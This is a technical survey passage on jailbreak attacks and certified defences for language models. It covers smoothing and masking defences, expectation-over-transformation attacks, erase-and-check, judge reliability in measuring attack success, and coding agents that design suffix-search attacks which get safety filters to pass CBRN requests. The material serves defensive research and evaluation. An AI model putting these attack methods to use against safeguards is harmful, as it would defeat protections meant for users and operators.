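Full access to the defence lowered the robustness of the randomised defences by at most 20 percentage points, compared with 70 to 100 points for the deterministic ones. Chen and colleagues designed I²-GCG for deterministic defences and report that it did not converge reliably on strongly randomised ones, even with 1,000 steps. They therefore don't conclude that masking is safer than SmoothLLM, because masking may just obstruct the search more by adding more randomness.

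They also argue that 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. When they followed a harmful request with an instruction not to answer it, their masking detector classified the message as safe. They infer that the true robustness is far below the measured figure. The example shows that a short suffix can change the detector's decision, but it isn't a jailbreak, because a model that followed the instruction would refuse. An attacker needs a suffix that gets past the detector and still lets the model give the harmful answer.

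Their test of ICA, a fixed attack that fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, gives a stronger warning sign. On Vicuna, robustness to ICA was 66% without a defence, 30% with masking and 16% with random replacement. ICA uses no information about the defence, yet it did much better than the white-box search, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. However, ICA's prompts are much longer than 20 tokens, which gives it more freedom than the suffix attack. The refusal-phrase judge may also have inflated ICA's success. Robey and colleagues found that heavy noise can make a model reply that the question makes no sense, and that this kind of judge counts such replies as jailbreaks.

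Randomness makes the search harder because the same suffix gets a different loss on each draw. With β = 0.25, all 20 tokens of a suffix survive in only 0.3% of draws. Suppose two suffixes have average losses of 1.9 and 2.0, and each draw varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who compares one draw of each will choose the worse suffix 44% of the time. Picking the lowest of 512 noisy losses is even less reliable, because a mediocre suffix may get the lowest loss by chance.

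### Averaging over the randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the averaging that Athalye and colleagues used against randomised image defences. Instead of the loss on one noisy input, the attacker minimises the average over K of them:

L_EOT(x) = (1/K) · Σ L(z_k), where each z_k is drawn from p(z | x)

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the defence turns input x into z. In the example above, averaging 100 draws per suffix lowers the chance of choosing the worse one from 44% to 8%. But 100 draws for each of 512 candidates means 51,200 loss evaluations per step, as many as I²-GCG's reference version makes in its whole 100-step run. That run took about 11 minutes per request, so 100 averaged steps would take about 18 hours. An attacker can reduce the number of draws needed by using the same random masks for every candidate in a step, which removes some of the noise from the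 comparison.

Testing a randomised defence with an attack that uses too few random draws can make the defence look stronger than it is. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a randomised image defence and found that raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy under attack by about 6 percentage points for the smallest image changes and about 19 for larger ones. For the largest changes, going from 10 draws to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6 points, so 10 draws were too few.

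An attacker who averages over a defence's randomness still can't know which random numbers it will draw next. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore likens EOT to a transfer attack, since the attacker optimises against an average system and then faces a single random version of it. However, an attacker can often resubmit the same prompt to get a new draw, so an ASR for a randomised defence means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of attempts per prompt.

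Attacks of this kind on language models seem to be rare. Robey and colleagues tried one on their own defence, SmoothLLM. They first wanted to average GCG's gradients over the noisy copies, but changing characters also changes how the text splits into tokens, so the copies differ in length and their gradients can't be added position by position. Instead, they optimised suffixes using the loss averaged over copies with randomly changed suffix tokens, then tested them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no more successful than ones optimised on the undefended model.

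This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because the noise used during the search differed from the noise used in the test. The length problem also affects only gradients. A search that compares candidates by their losses, as RAILS and I²-GCG do, can average the losses of character-level copies even when the copies have different numbers of tokens. The reinforcement learning and search methods of Nasr and colleagues don't need gradients either, but none of the twelve defences they attacked used smoothing.

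### SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the attack

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it stops an attack:

P(attack stopped) = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies, and α is the probability that the noise makes a single copy harmless. Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails if and only if at least k of its characters change.

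The value of k largely decides the result. In their Llama 2 experiments, prompts averaged 168 characters, including a suffix averaging 96. At those lengths, with q = 5, the defence picks 8 characters to change. If k = 2, at least two of them fall in the suffix in about 99% of copies, and a vote over ten copies almost never fails. If k = 8, all eight must fall in the suffix, which happens in about 1% of copies, and the vote almost always fails.

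An attacker can look for a suffix with a high k, or a natural-language prompt that still works with typing errors. The formula therefore describes SmoothLLM's performance against suffixes of known fragility, but gives no guarantee against all suffixes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a suffix with at least k changes to work with probability up to ε. This fits real suffixes better, but ε still depends on the attack.

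### The worst detector consistent with one score

Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, gives a guarantee that covers every attack within a set number of changes. Chen and colleagues apply it to a safety detector f, which gives each text a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector g averages that score over the random noise:

g(x) = E[f(z)], where z is drawn from p(z | x)

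The clean score, p_A, is the value of g on the original harmful request, x. The system flags a message if g is at least a threshold τ. The question is how far g can fall if an attacker changes d tokens of x to produce x_adv.

A large neural network is too complicated to analyse directly, so the proof uses only one fact about f, its clean score. It calculates the lowest score that any detector with that clean score could give x_adv, and f's score on x_adv can't be lower than this.

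Finding this worst detector is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with items that each have a weight and a value. The items are all the texts z that the noise could produce. A text's weight is p(z | x), its probability when the input is the original request, and its value is p(z | x_adv), its probability when the input is the attacker's version. The flagged texts must have a total weight of p_A, and the worst detector makes their total value as small as possible. It does this by flagging texts in increasing order of the likelihood ratio p(z | x_adv) / p(z | x) until their weights add up to p_A. It can flag the last text partially, by giving it a score between 0 and 1.

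Suppose a detector looks for pirate talk, and an attacker changes the one-word message "ship" to "tea". The vocabulary has three words. The noise keeps a word with probability 60% and replaces it with each of the other two with probability 20%. The clean score is 0.9.

| Text after noise | Probability from "ship" | Probability from "tea" | Ratio | Worst detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1 |
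| map | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| tea | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 |

The worst detector's score on "ship" is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, as required. On "tea" it is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Any detector with a clean score of 0.9 therefore scores at least 0.7 after the change. Nobody can prove a higher bound from the clean score alone, because the detector in the table scores exactly 0.7.

### The masking bound

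With random masking, the noisy texts fall into only two groups. Suppose the attacker changes d tokens.

- **The noise masks all d changed positions.** This happens with probability β^d. The original and the attacked message then look identical, so the likelihood ratio is 1.
- **At least one changed position stays visible.** This happens with probability 1 − β^d. The text shows an original token that the attacker has replaced, so it could not have come from the attacked message, and the ratio is 0.

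The worst detector flags the second group first, because those texts add nothing to its score on the attacked message. They can account for up to 1 − β^d of the clean score, and only the remainder carries over:

g(x_adv) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d)

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound says nothing. The certified radius is the largest d for which it is still at least τ. Take p_A = 0.95, β = 0.9 and τ = 0.5:

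- With d = 5, β^d is 0.590 and the bound is 0.540, so the system still flags the message.
- With d = 6, β^d is 0.531 and the bound is 0.481, which is below the threshold.

The certified radius is therefore 5. But the noise leaves the detector only about one token in ten, and a clean score of 0.95 is hard to reach with so little text. Harmful requests in AdvBench average about 16 tokens, and the noise would hide all 16 in 19% of draws, so a detector that doesn't flag blank messages could score at most 0.81. If a request loses its harmful meaning when three particular tokens are all hidden, a detector that flags only text that is still harmful can score at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, which is too low to flag even the original request.

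Less masking makes the request easier to recognise but weakens the bound. Even with a perfect clean score, the bound is β^d for d changed tokens, so with β = 0.25 a single changed token lowers it to 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, no β below 0.5 can certify even one change.

Random replacement avoids the strict division into two groups because it can turn any input into any text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) prefers it for suffix attacks for this reason. Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement gives a radius at least as large as masking does at the same clean score, for all but extreme values of β. But the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. With 50,257 tokens, the two radii differed in only one of the 12 combinations of settings they compared.

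### Certified radii in practice

Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046 to get useful radii with light noise. The system flags a message if the detector would flag at least about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. They chose this value by drawing 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless prompt in a calibration set. When the detector flagged none of a prompt's copies, they could say with 99% confidence that the false-alarm rate for that prompt was below the threshold. They did not check the threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts.

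For each harmful request, they estimated the clean score from a million noisy copies and used the lower end of a 99% confidence interval in the proof. Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. The table gives the average certified radius for 50 AdvBench requests when the attacker may change tokens anywhere, with β = 0.1. Each column is for a model used as the detector. SmoothLLM's radius is measured in characters.

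| Defence | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Replacement | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| SmoothLLM | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

For the GPT-4o detector, the proof therefore covers about two changed tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker could change a similar number in such short requests, 2.12 on average, before the harmful meaning might disappear.

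The radii depend heavily on the threshold. Across three of the detectors, the average radius with masking was 1.64 at the chosen threshold, 1.15 at 0.001, and zero at 0.1 or 0.5. A low threshold also takes a lot of computation to apply. If an attack has pushed a message's score down to 0.000046, an operator needs about 100,000 noisy copies for a 99% chance that the detector flags at least one.

In the suffix setting, Chen and colleagues added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. The Llama-3-8B detector then had an average radius of 6.41 with replacement and 6.57 with masking. The radius is the number of substitutions within the noisy region, not the length of a suffix that an attacker may add. The usual adversarial suffix has 20 tokens, about three times the average radius. With masking, no request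 can have a radius above 7 at these settings, because 0.25⁸ is below the threshold. The proof therefore gives no lower bound on robustness to the 20-token attacks that left measured robustness at 80% or more.

Stronger noise raises the suffix radius to 11.47 at β = 0.5 with replacement, and to infinity at β = 1. The radius is infinite only because the detector ignores everything after the first ten tokens, so it would flag a harmful request even if the user withdrew it in the next sentence.

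All these radii concern the detector's decision, so they don't show that the model's answer would be safe or that the detector was right about the original message. When GPT-4o restored the masked text, the average radius rose to 2.76, above the 2.12 estimated from the meaning of the requests. This may be because GPT-4o filled in a harmful request from context after the attacker had removed the harmful words.

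The proof also doesn't cover insertions or deletions. Adding one word at the start of a message shifts every later token, so a comparison by position can count nearly all of them as changed. A paraphrase or translation usually involves far more than two substitutions.

In principle, smoothing can also certify answers. The function f would be the whole model followed by a judge, and g would be the probability of a safe answer to a noisy prompt. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, using a classifier on the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues describe a similar formulation but expect useful certificates to be hard to obtain, and their experiments cover only detectors. Such a guarantee would also depend on the judge's accuracy.

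### Erase-and-check

An earlier certificate covers up to 20 added tokens by relying on the fact that suffix attacks put them all at the end of the message. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on the whole message, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each removal. It flags the message if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to a request and the procedure erases up to 20, one version is the original request, so any request that the filter flags on its own is still flagged with the suffix attached.

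The guarantee holds however the attacker found the suffix, and calculating it requires no attacks. The share of harmful requests it covers equals the filter's accuracy on those requests without a suffix, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier. With up to 20 tokens erased, the two versions correctly passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts. ChatGPT wrote those prompts, which included questions about solar energy and Marie Curie, so the test is weak evidence of how the filters treat harmless requests that sound dangerous.

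Erase-and-check covers longer suffixes than a majority vote could because it treats a message as harmful if any shortened version is flagged. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could guarantee protection against at most 10 added tokens. Chen and colleagues don't compare their suffix radii directly with this certificate, because the two allow different changes to the message.

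The number of filter checks rises steeply if the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the message, not just at the end. For a 36-token message, erasing up to 20 tokens from the end takes 21 checks, while erasing up to 20 tokens from any positions would take more than 50 billion. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version for suffixes that checks only a random subset of the shortened messages. It detected more than 90% of GCG prompts with 30% of the checks, but it does not provide the guarantee.

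The proof assumes that adding a suffix leaves the request's own tokens unchanged. In the earlier example, "Draw a star" followed directly by "fish map!" contains the single token "starfish". Erasing whole tokens from the end then gives "Draw a" but never "Draw a star", so the guarantee doesn't apply. An implementation could avoid this by erasing characters instead of tokens, but it would need more checks. Like the smoothing certificates, erase-and-check offers no guarantee for a harmful request worded in a way that the filter fails to recognise.

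## Human checks of what counts as a successful attack

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on a judge that decides which answers count as successful attacks. The judge is usually a program, because an attack can produce thousands of answers. People who label the same answers often disagree with the program, especially when the answers come from models under attack.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a success. A prompted judge is a general chat model with grading instructions. A fine-tuned judge, such as the HarmBench classifier or Llama Guard, is a model trained specifically to assess answers.

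Suppose bread recipes are forbidden, and a model under attack replies, "Of course! Here is a wonderful recipe. Bread has brought families together for centuries." A word-matching judge finds no refusal phrase and counts the attack as a success. This is a false positive, because the reply contains no recipe. A person can see that, but the agreeable tone might also mislead the other kinds of judge. If the model apologised first and then listed the ingredients and baking time, a word-matching judge would miss a real success, which is a false negative.

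*JailbreakBench* (2024) compared judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 answers. Word matching agreed with the experts on 56.0% of them, the HarmBench classifier on 78.3%, and two large prompted models on more than 90%. In a similar test on 100 answers, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that word matching and a GPT-4 judge both missed 13.2% of the harmful answers. But word matching also flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. (Chen and colleagues used word matching in their I²-GCG tests.)

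Smaller prompted judges can be much worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. The last column gives the ASRs implied by Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR on the same answers |
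|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Gao didn't tune the grading instructions, so better wording might have helped the prompted models. The answers also came from a set the HarmBench team built to validate their classifier.

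A judge can be accurate overall and still count many failed attacks as successes. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best judge agreed with people on 92.3% of answers in one dataset, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. On a second dataset, which left out refusals, JailbreakBench's judge had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of only 64.7%, so about a third of the successes it counted were false.

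### Judges on models under attack

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested how well automated judges agree with people when models are under attack. They used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to attack four models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were GCG, GCG with the REINFORCE objective, PAIR, best-of-N and repeated sampling of answers to the plain request.

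People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful. A stricter definition would lower the human-rated success rates further. The team labelled 2,370 answers and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The ICML abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives this total, although one passage of the preprint gives 6,442. People rated 1,437 answers (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless. The preprint seems to swap these percentages, since it also reports fewer answers at each higher rating.

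The team then tested four fine-tuned judges on 2,746 of the answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. Random guessing would score 50%. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Three kinds of change affected the results:

- **Attack:** on Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge was best at separating harmful from harmless answers under GCG and worst under GCG with REINFORCE. The chance that it scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one was 64% and 48%, respectively.
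- **Model:** for repeated sampling of the plain request, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the large Gemma model. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.
- **Subject:** accuracy varied between categories of harm, and even more between individual requests.

These effects interact, so an attack that is hard to judge on one model may be easier to judge on another. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, also found that how often automated judges agreed with people depended on the model under attack. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT-4.1-mini judge made fewer such errors but agreed with people less often overall.

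### What the missing labels hide

Schwinn and colleagues first ran StrongREJECT on every answer and gave people only those it flagged as harmful, so the near-chance accuracy applies only to that subset. This filter removed the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. For example, a judge that is right about 900 obvious refusals but only half of the other 100 answers has an overall accuracy of 95%. High agreement in earlier studies and near-chance results here can therefore both be correct.

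StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in the balanced set, so a judge that always agreed with it would score 50%. An accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that a judge makes the same mistakes as StrongREJECT rather than giving random verdicts. JailJudge separates harmful from harmless answers only weakly, which suggests that moving its threshold would not solve the problem.

Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as harmless, so the study can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers, and people confirm that 20 of them are harmful. If 2% of the other 950 are also harmful, the judge has missed 19 successes, nearly as many as it found. Schwinn and colleagues chose this design because best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and labelling all the failures would have used up their budget.

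### How attacks collect false positives

As in the re-test of circuit breakers, extra answers also collect the judge's mistakes. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false positive among n harmless answers:

1 − (1 − ε)^n

Here ε is the judge's false-positive rate. With ε = 1%, the probability is 39% for 50 answers and 99% for 500. With enough attempts, the ASR therefore approaches 100% even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

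An attack that uses the judge's score to guide its search can accumulate the judge's errors faster. If the judge wrongly gives a harmless answer a high score, the search keeps that prompt and looks for similar ones. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks step by step and found that human ratings of the flagged answers did not rise consistently as the search went on. This does not prove that the attacks were only exploiting the judge, because the StrongREJECT filter had already removed most refusals from the early steps. An attack could have produced harmful answers more often without making each one more harmful.

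### Correcting the success rate

Labelling a sample of flagged answers gives an estimate of the judge's precision, p. For a request with K flagged answers, the probability that at least one is truly harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The precision-corrected ASR is the average of this over all B requests:

corrected ASR = (1/B) · Σ [1 − (1 − p)^K_z], summed over requests z = 1, …, B

Suppose p = 0.4, and three requests have 1, 3 and 0 flagged answers. The three terms are 0.4, 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 and 0, so the corrected ASR is 39%. The uncorrected figure is 67%, because two of the three requests have at least one flagged answer.

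Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by precision, which would give 27% here. That suits a test with one answer per request, but it ignores the extra evidence when a request has several flagged answers. When Schwinn and colleagues applied this simpler correction, best-of-N fell from the highest ASR in their comparison to the lowest. Best-of-N often produces several flagged answers per request, so the correction may have lowered its ASR too much.

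The longer formula can also give too high an ASR, because it assumes that the judge's errors are independent and equally common for every request. If all three flagged answers in the example contain the same misleading phrase, they are no better evidence than one, and the corrected ASR falls back to 27%. But if the errors are independent and precision is 22%, as in the human-labelled set, 12 flagged answers would give a 95% chance that at least one was harmful.

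Uncertainty about p lowers the estimate on average. If the true value is 0.4 but a small sample is equally likely to give 0.2 or 0.6, the average result for K = 3 is 0.71 instead of 0.78. The formula also leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed. *All you need to break LLMs* estimates p separately for each attack and target and applies the correction to trained attacker models.

### Easier and harder test sets

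ReliableBench, one of two datasets released by Schwinn and colleagues, contains the 41 of their 100 requests on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy was 70% on these requests, compared with either 53% or 57% on all 100 (the paper gives both figures). The team chose the requests using the same labels it used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new answers may be lower. Judges still got three in ten of these contested answers wrong, and a test that drops the requests that are hardest to judge provides little evidence about those kinds of harm.

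JudgeStressTest is meant for testing new judges and contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. To check that the difficulty was not specific to particular judges, the team held out each judge in turn and measured its accuracy on answers that the other three had all got wrong. Three of the judges, whose overall accuracies were 51% to 59%, scored only 17% to 30% on these answers.

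Since judges share mistakes, a vote among them offers limited protection. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance score:

S = 1 + q · log₂ q + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

Here q is the share of judges that label an answer harmful. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

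### Why one answer is too few

Many evaluations generate a single greedy answer to the final attack prompt. Deployed models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. If 2% of answers to a prompt are harmful, a test with one answer will almost always miss them, but someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

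*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 100 HarmBench requests, with StrongREJECT as the judge. Two people also labelled 400 of the flagged answers. They confirmed 59% of the flagged greedy answers, and 54% in cases where the judge had flagged only one of many sampled answers. The table shows GCG's results. The corrected columns multiply the reported greedy rates by 59% and the reported rates for 50 answers by 54%. The second correction is cautious because it treats every broken request as if it had only one flagged answer.

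| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers | 1 answer, corrected | 50 answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 15% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 19% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after agreeing | 6% | 37% | 4% | 20% |

Even with the cautious correction, success is much higher with 50 answers. Gemma also looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one answer but less robust with 50. (The paper's own corrected figures for Gemma are 20% and 70%. Its single-answer corrections imply a precision of about 79%, which doesn't match the 59% in the text.)

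Across all the experiments, greedy answers counted as harmful about as often as single sampled answers (16.4% and 14.1%, not a statistically significant difference). Evaluations understate the risk because they stop after one answer. Repeating greedy decoding would not fix this, because it gives the same answer each time.

The average success rate per answer does not determine the success rate over many tries. Suppose two requests each have a 20% chance of a harmful answer on each try. After ten tries at each request, the expected attack success rate (ASR) is 89%. If the chances are instead 0% and 40%, the average per answer is still 20%, but the expected ASR after ten tries is only 50%. An evaluator therefore needs to record results for each request separately.

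With a pool of m answers to a request, of which the judge flags k, the expected success with n of them is:

1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers from m, and the fraction is the probability that all n are harmless. If 2 of 50 answers are flagged, the expected success with ten answers is 1 − (40 × 39)/(50 × 49) = 36%. The usual shortcut, 1 − (1 − k/m)^n, gives 34%. *All you need to break LLMs* shows that the shortcut is too low on average. An evaluator can also use the exact formula to compare attacks at the same number of answers when one attack has produced more.

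Comparisons often ignore how many answers each method gets. The main example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is a paper that reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for a new method and 31% for GCG. The new method chose the best of 392 answers, while GCG had one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per answer leads to at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 plain requests, at a high randomness setting, and got an ASR of 83% without any jailbreak. The judge may have inflated this figure, since Beyer and colleagues found that answers from Llama 3.1 became incoherent at similar settings.

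### Dividing compute between searching and sampling

An attacker with a fixed budget can spend it on improving the prompt or on drawing more answers. Beyer and colleagues write the limit as:

Σ (C_search + n_t · C_sample) ≤ budget, summed over search steps t

Here n_t is the number of answers drawn at step t. One GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens, so a run of 250 steps with one final answer takes as much as a run of 245 steps with 461 answers. A PAIR step takes as much computation as 35 answers, and a step of GCG with REINFORCE takes as much as 392.

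The plans that matched the harm of the standard attacks with the least computation drew 100 to 200 answers and ran fewer search steps, which cut computation by up to a factor of 100. At equal computation, sampling raised ASR by up to 37 percentage points. Drawing all the answers from the final prompt worked about as well as drawing them from prompts throughout the search. These calculations leave out judging, which adds work for every answer, and the time savings depend on generating answers in large batches.

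Attacks on stronger models still need some searching. Against the circuit-breaker model, sampling 1,000 answers to each plain request succeeded for only 9% to 13% of requests, depending on the randomness setting.

Sampling the same number of answers from the prompt at each step shows whether a search is improving its prompts or just getting more tries. Beyer and colleagues made per-step evaluation the default in their AdversariaLLM toolbox. In the sampling study, only GCG's prompts improved consistently as the search ran, though PAIR's improved to a lesser extent. GCG mostly reduced refusals. The share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful barely changed on three of the four models.

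The number of answers can change which loss looks better. Beyer and colleagues tried a loss that makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, whereas the usual loss pushes the model towards an agreeable opening. On Llama 3.1, after 250 steps, the new loss did worse than the usual one with one answer (29% versus 37%) but better with 50 (84% versus 79%).

### Errors that favour or harm a defence

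False positives make a defence look weaker and false negatives make it look stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR for a test with one answer per request:

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (the same as recall), and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If TPR is 90% and FPR is 30% on the first system, its measured ASR is 60%. If TPR is 76% and FPR is 16% on the second, its measured ASR is 46%. If the first system were a model without a defence and the second the same model with one, the defence would seem to lower ASR by 14 percentage points even though it had no effect. If the error rates were swapped, the defence would seem to make the model less safe.

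Defences can change the judge's error rates because they change how a model writes. Circuit breakers often produce gibberish, and *All you need to break LLMs* reports that two versions of Llama Guard gave some of it high harm scores, which would make the defence look worse than it is. A model that refuses and then complies can have the opposite effect. When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of harmful answers, the prompted judges changed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts to "harmless". The HarmBench classifier changed only 0.4%, but adding GCG suffixes optimised against it to the answers reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that style changes alone could raise a judge's false-negative rate by up to 24 percentage points.

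Requests that aren't clearly harmful can also inflate the count of successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Even a judge that correctly recognises compliance will count answers to harmless requests as successful attacks, although they have nothing to do with safety.

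If an evaluator knows both error rates for the system under test, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first system above, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%, and the second system's figures give the same result. Estimating TPR and FPR requires human labels for some of the answers the judge marked as harmless. Neither the *Coin Flip* study nor the precision correction includes such labels.

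## Attacks designed by AI agents and trained attacker models

Adapting an attack to each defence takes time and skill. Researchers have begun to hand parts of this work to AI systems, either by having coding agents write new search algorithms or by training a language model to write the attack prompts.

### How coding agents develop an attack

The comparison of more than 30 attacks in *Claudini* also served as a starting library for coding agents. In most experiments the agent was Claude Opus 4.6. It received the code and results of 33 existing attacks, along with a script for scoring new ones, and then repeated a cycle:

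1. Read the earlier methods and their results.
2. Write a new or changed search algorithm.
3. Run it with a fixed suffix length and a fixed compute budget, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs).
4. Study the results and start again.

The agent writes a program that searches for a suffix rather than writing the suffix itself, and the score is the token-forcing loss. Each run used five A100 GPUs and an ordinary agent subscription costing $20 to $200.

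### Results on held-out requests

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI filter model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeds if the filter labels a harmful request as safe, so the test needs no judge. A real attacker would still have to jailbreak the model the filter protects.

The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with 300 times the compute per attack. They ran the whole process twice. (I-GCG here is not Jia and colleagues' attack.)

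| Method | Loss, development request | Loss, held-out requests | Held-out ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The earlier methods had the lowest loss on the development request and the highest on the others, so choosing a method by its development loss would have meant picking the wrong one. With 40 requests, the 95% intervals are about 65% to 90% for the best agent-designed method and 33% to 63% for I-GCG. The researchers reported the version from each run that did best on the held-out requests, which may slightly overstate the agents' results, although I-GCG was also the best of many.

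The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions. The agents had developed these methods on three unrelated models by forcing them to output random ten-token sequences. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method can reach a low loss only by searching well. The agents' best methods made Meta-SecAlign-70B print "Hacked" on all 50 prompts, compared with 82% for the best earlier method with automatically tuned settings. On the 8B version, the best agent-designed method reached 92%.

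The Meta-SecAlign test fed token IDs directly into the model without checking that they would stay the same after being decoded to text and tokenized again, so the 100% result applies to an attacker who controls the token input.

The figures have also changed between versions. An earlier abstract of *Claudini* reported 40% for the agents' attacks and at most 10% for the baselines on the filter, and 100% and 56% on Meta-SecAlign-70B. The agents' attacks lead in both versions, but their lead on Meta-SecAlign has shrunk from 44 percentage points to 18.

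### Automatic tuning and the method library

Most attacks have settings that their inventors chose by hand, so the agents might only have found better settings. To check this, the researchers ran Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods, while the agent had 100 experiments in total. The table gives the loss on held-out random targets for some of the methods. The last row is the agent-designed method that reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

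| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's method has the lowest average, but much of its advantage comes from Qwen2.5. On Llama 2, it did worse than tuned GCG and slightly worse than GCG with its usual settings. Optuna tuned the settings only on Qwen2.5, while the agent also worked on Llama 2 and Gemma 7B, so the comparison on Llama 2 should have favoured the agent. These results suggest that no method in the table is reliable for every model.

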